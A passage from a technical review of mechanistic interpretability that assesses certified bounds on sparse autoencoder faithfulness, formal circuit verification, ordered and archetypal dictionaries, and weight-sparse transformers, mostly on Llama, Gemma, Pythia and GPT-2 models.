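Here ε is the reconstruction loss gap, the average absolute difference between the loss with and without the SAE. The support mismatch η is the share of inputs that need a latent from outside the pool. The restriction could change the loss on those inputs by up to Δ, so the inequality includes the full Δ for each one.

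Nobody can measure these quantities on all text, but Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N random samples is likely to be from the true average. With its margins added, the following certificate holds with probability at least 1 − p, where hats mark measured values:

R(M) ≤ R̂(proxy) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/p) / 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/p) / 2N).

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with N = 10,000 passages of 32 tokens and p = 0.05, the terms are

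6.206 + 0.915 + 16.97 × 0.0029 + 0.486 + 0.263 ≈ 7.92 bits.

A uniform guess scores 16.97 bits, so the bound is not vacuous.

### Why go through the SAE?

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model gives a much tighter bound on its loss, 5.50 bits on the same layer's test data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and present the certificate as a test of the SAE. If the bound through the SAE is still informative, the reconstruction has kept enough of what the model needs for prediction.

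Much of the difference between 5.50 and 7.92 comes from the certificate double-counting the increase in loss caused by the SAE. The proxy's loss of 6.21 bits is already about 0.92 above the model's 5.29, and the loss gap adds another 0.92. The loss gap alone is more informative about the SAE. With its margin, it shows that the SAE changes the loss by at most about 1.18 bits on average.

The table gives the results for the main SAE on each of three models. The passages are short and half of every prediction is a uniform guess, so all the losses are high. The number of passages, the SAE and its position all differ between models, so the rows don't show whether larger models are harder to certify.

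| Model and layer | Passages | Model's measured loss | Proxy's measured loss | Direct bound | Bound through the SAE | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

### Results by layer

On GPT-2 Small, the bound was about the same at all six layers tested, from 0 to 10. Gemma-2B was tested only at layer 12. On Llama-3-8B, the bound varied greatly between layers. The last column below shows what the bound would be with unlimited test data, when the sampling margins vanish.

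| Llama-3-8B layer | Loss gap (bits) | Proxy and model agree on the likeliest next token | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 50% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 |

At layers 4 to 16, the bound stays above the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess however much text one tests, so it is vacuous. The proxies at the earliest layers are also close to useless in practice. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, the model scored 63%, the layer-4 proxy 27% and the layer-30 proxy 58%.

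Early-layer errors pass through more of the model, but this explains only part of the pattern. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared layers over the same number of later steps, late-layer reconstructions were more accurate from the start and their errors grew less.

The vacuous results in the early layers may be partly due to how few latents were kept. To treat all models alike, the researchers kept only the 64 most active latents on each token, a third of the 192 that the Llama SAEs were trained to use. At layer 30, the strictest version of the certificate needed about 774,000 passages to become informative with 16 latents, but about 1,000 with 128.

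### What a certificate allows

Beating a uniform guess is a low standard. The certificate counts the loss added by the SAE twice, so with enough data a Llama SAE can pass while adding as much as about 5.8 bits per token, half the gap between the model's loss and that of a uniform guess. The layer-20 SAE passes even though its proxy agrees with the model on the most likely next token only 36% of the time.

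The certificate can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the SAE. When the researchers removed from the pool every latent that had fired fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, the layer-30 proxy's loss stayed at 6.21 bits. But the bound rose to 22.9 bits, because 89% of inputs now needed a missing latent and the calculation applied the maximum penalty to each of them.

The guarantee covers only text like the test passages, which came from English web pages. The bounds for all three models remained informative when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but became vacuous when all the tokens were random.

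Even on ordinary text, a loss gap that averages at most 1.18 bits could still reach the largest possible change, 16.97 bits, on 7% of passages, which would be a serious failure. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also make no claim about what the latents mean.

### What happens when someone rewords a sentence

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every input in some set. For language, an obvious set is a sentence and its rewordings, since a label that applies to one should usually apply to the others. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied SAEs and transcoders for five models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between the 20 most active latents before and after a change by dividing the number of latents in both sets by the number in either.

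For changes about as large as replacing one word with a synonym, the average overlap across layers was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the dictionary. For changes about as large as rephrasing the whole sentence, it was between 0.13 and 0.54. An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 latents stayed the same, and 0.13 means about five did.

These figures are for bad cases, not typical rewordings. The researchers ran many rewordings of each sentence through the model, drew a box around the resulting activation vectors, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. That point may not correspond to any sentence. The overlap between real rewordings is probably higher, but a more thorough search of the box might find a point with even less.

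Two studies of real text also give reason for caution. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrases to test TopK SAEs. In these SAEs, a slight change in a latent's score can push it out of the top k and switch it off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changes the meaning of text in controlled ways and finds that the change in the set of active latents doesn't match the change in meaning as people judge it.

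### Bounding the error over a whole region

Ladner and Althoff call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model on a region H if

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every activation vector h in H,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For a transcoder, the condition is ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ, with TC(h) as the transcoder's output. Any SAE meets the definition for a large enough δ, so the question is how small a δ one can prove.

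H is the box around a sentence's rewordings, which contains infinitely many points. To cover them all, the researchers use reachability analysis, which passes the whole region through the network at once:

1. They represent the region as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1.
2. Linear steps transform this shape exactly.
3. At each nonlinear step, they replace the function with a straight line and an error margin. For example, if a ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output always lies within 0.375 of 0.75x + 0.375.
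4. They do this for the model's layer and its stand-in, subtract one result from the other, and check whether the difference fits within δ of zero in every coordinate. For an SAE, the layer's side of the comparison is simply h.

The final shape always contains every possible error, so the certified δ is safe, but it may be larger than necessary because each margin adds slack. An SAE has only one nonlinear step, between two linear ones, which greatly reduces the computation needed. For GPT-2's 24,576 latents, a shortcut based on this structure reduces the main computation by a factor of 32. The calculation took about 1.4 minutes per layer for a typical sentence on a laptop.

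The researchers also searched for large errors, and the worst one they found gives a lower limit on the true δ. At layer 1 of GPT-2, they certified a δ below 1 for the typical sentence. In later layers both the certified bound and the worst error found were larger, so the SAEs really are less faithful there.

For an SAE at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the typical δ was between 0.055 and 0.225 for synonym replacements and between 0.19 and 1.94 for whole-sentence rephrasings. For the rephrasings, the verifier could determine whether a latent was among the k largest for only about 35 of the 131,072 latents, but it still bounded the error. A guarantee about reconstruction can therefore hold even when the activity of almost all latents is uncertain.

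One weakness of this definition is that δ depends on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream. Rotating an error of (1, 0) by 45 degrees turns it into (0.71, 0.71), which reduces its largest coordinate from 1 to 0.71. The rotation also changes the box around the rewordings. Two models that compute the same function could therefore get different values of δ, whereas the certificate based on loss would be the same for both.

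### Training for a smaller certified error

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with an extra loss term that penalises the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training cut the certified error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active latents on the original sentences from 74 to 14.

The remaining bound was large. The median certified δ was about 50, but the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centre along their widest axis, so always returning the centre of such a box would give an error of at most about 0.7 within it.

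Training also seems to have made the SAE less accurate on the original sentences. When the researchers shrank the region to within 0.01 of the original activation vector in each coordinate, training raised the median bound from 11 to 30. In a region this small, most of the retrained SAE's bound is probably ordinary reconstruction error.

The same calculation gives the highest and lowest possible value of each latent before the cut-off. A latent is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. Even after training, only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test. The others may also stay active in practice, but the method can't prove it.

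The SAE may not be the only cause of the instability, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor rewordings. If the model treats two sentences differently, a faithful SAE should show a difference. Stability alone also doesn't show that an SAE is good, since an SAE that always activated the same latents would have perfect overlap and reveal nothing.

### From one layer to the whole model

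Ladner and Althoff built a separate box at each layer from the rewordings of a sentence they tried. They did this because the enclosures currently become too loose to pass the set of all rewordings through the model layer by layer, which would be ideal. Another rewording could produce an activation vector outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

One proposal is to join the layers by proving that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for that. Enlarging them would loosen the error bounds, which are already weak. Even a complete chain of these proofs would only bound the error at each layer, and determining how those errors affect the model's output would require a separate argument.

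### Verifying the network without a dictionary

Another approach avoids the SAE's reconstruction error by verifying parts of the network itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* looks for circuits, subsets of a network's components that reproduce its behaviour on some task when the other components are switched off or held at fixed values. The method runs the circuit and the full network on the same input and uses a verifier to check whether their outputs stay close for every input within a small distance of the given examples. It removes components one at a time for as long as the verifier can prove this.

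In tests on four image networks, all the resulting circuits had this guarantee. Circuits found by checking only sample inputs stayed faithful throughout the region in 10% to 47% of cases. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

A second guarantee covers the components outside the circuit. Researchers usually set them to zero or to their average, but a circuit may work only for that choice. The method can prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every combination of values those components take across a region of inputs.

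Neither guarantee makes the circuit unique. One of the paper's examples is a small logical network whose output always equals its second input, x₂. One circuit in it computes x₂ directly. Another has two components, one computing x₁ and the other computing whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, which together determine x₂. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, and each fails if any part is removed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that such methods certify behaviour without supplying a unique true circuit.

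### Larger circuits, with weaker claims

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, but only after changing the model. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. In the trained model, a circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, which is not enough for a proof. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit found included all 144 attention heads.

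Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs and adjusted how those programs wrote to the residual stream. The resulting circuit has three connections and chooses correctly on all 1,280 listed prompts. Running the circuit on each prompt would have been enough to show this, but the proof also shows that the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final activation vector changes by up to 0.01.

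This part of the proof is simple because the last step is linear. If the correct mark scores m higher than the other, and u is the difference between the two marks' output directions, changing each coordinate by less than m/‖u‖₁ cannot reverse the choice. The proof doesn't apply to the original model, which also has other ways to do the task. With the two selected heads removed, the original model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

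In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove instead that a circuit doesn't depend on a few of the examples used to find it. They run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only its consistent decisions about which components to include or exclude. If each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a subset, and the method makes the same decision about a component in more than 90% of subsets, that decision won't change under any four additions, removals or replacements of examples. On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. But a method that consistently chose the wrong components would also pass.

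The guarantees that cover more of a network's computation have so far worked only on smaller networks. The four image networks verified from input to output had at most 72 filters, and the one for handwritten digits had 10,479 parameters. Ladner and Althoff reached 2.6 billion parameters by checking one layer at a time, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal reached 8 billion by bounding an average.

| Work | Largest language model | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves open |
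|---|---|---|---|
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Llama-3-8B, SAE at one layer | Average loss on random English web text, with 95% confidence | Rare inputs, other kinds of text, what the latents mean |
| Ladner and Althoff | Gemma 2 2B, one layer at a time | Reconstruction error at every point in a box around known rewordings | Activations outside the box, effects on the output, most of the active latents |
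| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | None (small image networks) | Agreement between circuit and network for every input near the given examples | Language models, other circuits that are equally faithful |
| Somani | A modified model the size of GPT-2 Small | One choice between two tokens on 1,280 prompts | The original model, any other prompt or task |
| Anani and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Which components a method selects after a few changes to its examples | Whether those components are the ones the model uses |

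## Can the ambiguity be removed by a different dictionary or a different model?

No result so far guarantees that a dictionary or a circuit is unique, so researchers have also tried to remove the ambiguity directly. Some constrain the SAE so that fewer dictionaries qualify. Others train the language model itself to have neurons that people can interpret without a dictionary.

A constraint can make a solution unique without making it correct. Principal components, for example, are almost always unique apart from their signs, so every run finds the same ones. But they have to be perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than dimensions, so they can't be the features that the superposition hypothesis describes. They are a convention, like the choice of ground in a circuit. A constraint that makes every SAE run find the same features may likewise only fix a convention.

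### Putting the latents in order

Besides the identifiable SAEs and pooled dictionaries described earlier, one proposal is to give the latents a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the first latent to reconstruct activation vectors as well as it can alone, the first two to do so together, and so on. If Λₗ sets all but the first l entries of the code z to zero, the loss is

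L = average over l of ‖x − DΛₗz‖².

Matryoshka SAEs do the same for a few values of l, while ordered SAEs do it for all of them.

An ordered loss works well for an autoencoder without sparsity. Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1). Any two perpendicular directions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the ordinary loss is the same for every such pair. But if the first direction must also reconstruct them by itself, (1, 0) leaves an average squared error of 1, while a direction 45 degrees away leaves 2.5. The ordered loss is therefore lowest for the principal components.

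For sparse dictionaries, Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best ordered SAE has the true directions, sorted by how often they occur, if the activation vectors are exact sparse sums and the dictionary meets the spark condition. However, the theorem doesn't hold in general. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are equally common, always have strength 1 and never occur together, and one latent may be active. With both latents, the true dictionary has no error. With only its first latent, it misses half of the vectors, for an average error of 0.5. The ordered loss is therefore 0.25. A first latent halfway between the two features, along (0.89, 0.45), leaves an error of 0.2 in both cases, so the blend has a lower loss than the true dictionary. The same hedging affects the inner dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs.

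Blending did not dominate in the researchers' own artificial data, which had 100 features in 80 dimensions. The ordered SAE's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

On Gemma-2-2B, the gain was mostly in how consistently different runs ordered their latents. The positions of matched latents had a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between runs. But reordering latents is harmless, and researchers can already match them by direction. On average, the directions agreed less between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Only the early latents, somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of 4,096, were more stable.

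The later latents in an ordered SAE seem to learn little. When the researchers trained ordered SAEs on different text but from the same random seed, the latents ended up in nearly the same order, with an average cosine of 0.8. They suspect this happened because the later latents hardly moved from their starting points.

In a stitching test, 34% of the latents from a large ordered SAE improved a small one, compared with 74% for BatchTopK. Wang and colleagues conclude that small ordered dictionaries miss less. But the lower figure could also arise if many latents in the large ordered SAE had barely trained, because those would not improve the small SAE either.

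The method needs more computation and reconstructs activations slightly less accurately. Wang and colleagues write that ordering "effectively selects a canonical basis", but acknowledge that a badly chosen order could suppress equally valid alternatives.

### Keeping directions close to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the directions themselves. An ordinary SAE's decoder directions can end up far from any activation vector that the model produces. In an archetypal SAE, every direction is a weighted average of activation vectors:

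D = WC.

Here the rows of D are the directions, the rows of C are typical activation vectors, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the directions inside the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. The researchers grouped activation vectors into 32,000 clusters and used the centre of each as a typical vector. A relaxed version lets directions move slightly outside the hull.

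On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93. Explained variance was almost the same, at 0.893 compared with 0.895.

Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ, but it is vacuous. For two dictionaries of m directions built from the same data, the bound is 2√m‖A‖, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the activation vectors. Any two dictionaries inside the convex hull satisfy this bound.

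A simpler explanation for the measured stability is that every run in the published code starts with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compared pairs of runs throughout training on Pythia-160M. Archetypal dictionaries that started identical stayed almost identical. With different starts, the average distance between nearest directions (1 minus their cosine) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In this experiment, the constraint therefore made independent runs agree less.

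Cosine similarity can also overstate agreement when all the vectors share a large offset from the origin, because the offset makes them point in similar directions. Brzozowski and Chung found that the average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, but fell to about zero on both once they subtracted the mean activation vector. Fel and colleagues reported standardising their activations, which would also remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

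Statistics from the original paper fit this explanation. A single direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length of the archetypal dictionary, compared with 0.7% for the TopK one. Fel and colleagues interpret such concentration as a sign of better organisation, but a shared offset would also produce it.

Two other results in favour of archetypal SAEs don't depend on agreement between runs. In collages of four objects, individual latents detected the objects with about 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. In another image model, the final layer's weights for each class had an average cosine of 0.50 with the closest archetypal direction and 0.29 with the closest TopK one. The model uses those weights to classify images, so this is better evidence than stability that the model itself uses the directions. But the advantage may come from the cluster centres rather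 than the constraint, since images of one class tend to form clusters. Training an ordinary SAE from the same centres and repeating both tests would help show which is responsible.

Brzozowski and Chung also propose their own constraint, which requires each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of exactly 1. They report that this improves both reconstruction and agreement between seeds.

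### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, changed the SAE's training text instead of the SAE itself. They suspected that training on text unlike what the model had learned to handle produces latents that reflect the text more than the model. They gave each model only the marker that begins a document, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained SAEs on its activations from that text.

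On Pythia-2.8B, two runs on this text shared 29% of their latents at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, compared with 13% to 22% for runs on collections of instructions and answers. On Pythia-1.4B, they shared 71%, about the same as for two of the three instruction collections. Ordinary web text did as well or better on most of the other models. The table shows the share of latents that two runs had in common.

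| Model | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

One possible reason is that the generated text is less varied. The uniqueness theorems assume that features occur in many combinations, and a model that always starts from the same marker may produce fewer combinations. For example, the first tokens of the Pythia-2.8B texts covered only 3% of the model's vocabulary.

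Cho and colleagues found other benefits of training SAEs on the model's own text. These SAEs scored best in 12 of 18 probing comparisons and, in five of seven models, had fewer latents that often fired on random strings of tokens. But the method leaves the SAE's loss unchanged, so it doesn't rule out mixed directions. With only two seeds for each condition, small differences in the table could be due to chance.

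### Making the model sparse

A dictionary is ambiguous partly because the network it describes wasn't trained to be easy to describe. Researchers can also design networks that are easier to describe. Tracr, for example, converts a written program into transformer weights, so the purpose of every part is known in advance, but the model learns nothing from data. The softmax linear unit, an activation function proposed by Elhage and colleagues, increases the share of MLP neurons that respond to a single concept.

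Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by removing most of the connections. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights kept, from all of them at the start of training to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The models also set about three quarters of the values to zero at each point where an attention or MLP block reads from or writes to the residual stream.

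Sparse weights give the residual stream preferred axes. Suppose a neuron reads one coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, with the weights (2, 0). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes the weights to (1.41, 1.41), so the neuron needs two connections instead of one. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions, a random rotation would turn almost every zero into a non-zero weight. An ordinary transformer would compute the same function after such a rotation, but a sparse one would exceed its limit on connections. Swapping coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't change the number of connections, so only the order and signs of the coordinates remain ambiguous.

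The limit also discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates, because every neuron that uses the concept would then need a connection to each of them. Setting small values to zero similarly favors particular axes, because it acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change which values it removes.

A neuron in such a model is part of the computation, so there is no reconstruction and no error term. This is an advantage over an SAE latent, even when the neuron is hard to label.

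### Circuits small enough to read

Gao and colleagues looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. They trained a mask that froze as many neurons and other components as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task low. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

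The circuit that determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the other 32 could serve other purposes.

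A second circuit, which closes nested lists, measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both changes made the full model produce the wrong ending. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a similar mechanism.

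### Neurons and weights that still mix meanings

Some neurons in these circuits have one clear meaning on the task but respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be efficient, or that their models are too narrow to give every concept its own neuron.

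Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual MLP weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and asked a language model to write a short program that predicts where in a text the change matters. A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only at the predicted positions undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The program couldn't select more than half of all positions.

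About 15% of the non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed reliably. In two models with the same architecture, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the non-zero weights have no short description that works across the whole training distribution. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed. The test shows when a weight matters but not what it does.

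### Would a second training run give the same network?

Even if a model has preferred axes, another training run might not produce the same neurons. Gao and colleagues do not report whether circuits recur across random seeds. They found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different seeds, but two networks can make similar predictions by different means.

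Disagreement between training runs is less of a problem for sparse models than for SAEs. Two SAEs with different latents are competing descriptions of the same model, whereas two sparse transformers with different neurons are different models, so both sets of neurons can be real. The disagreement matters mainly if researchers want to apply what they learn from one model to another.

A circuit within one sparse model can still be ambiguous. To simplify the bracket circuit, the researchers removed an attention layer that largely duplicated an earlier one, then strengthened the earlier signal to compensate. A description that kept both layers would have been equally accurate.

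The paper also contains no formal proof about a circuit. It freezes all the other components at their averages, which tests only one setting of them. The paper notes that its circuits don't fully pass stricter tests, which replace supposedly irrelevant values with ones from other texts.

Sparse weights could make proofs easier, much as verification-aware training made an SAE's error easier to bound. For example, a neuron with few inputs would have few interactions to calculate. The quotation-mark circuit would be a natural first target, since Somani's proof covered the same choice but only after altering the model.

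### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software and training methods could reduce this somewhat, but modern chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, not scattered non-zero weights. The researchers expect that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, which makes it impractical to build frontier models this way. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on each token, but they don't avoid the problem because almost all of their weights are non-zero.

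Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Another 2026 project, by Drori, combined a sparse core with a dense output layer, which reduced language-modelling performance less than making the whole model sparse did.

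To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with a bridge at every layer. One part of each bridge converts dense activations into sparse ones, and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion and requires the predictions to stay close to the dense model's when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

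In a test with four-layer models, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These edits show that some sparse features correspond to something the dense model uses, but bridges bring back part of the original ambiguity. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual stream coordinates. The bridge's conversions between the two models have errors, and different sparse models might fit the same dense model equally well. The sparse model must reproduce the dense model's computation as well as its activations, which should rule out some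 alternatives that an ordinary SAE would allow. To find out how many remain, researchers could bridge several sparse models, trained from different seeds, to one dense model and check whether their circuits predict the same effects from edits to the dense model.
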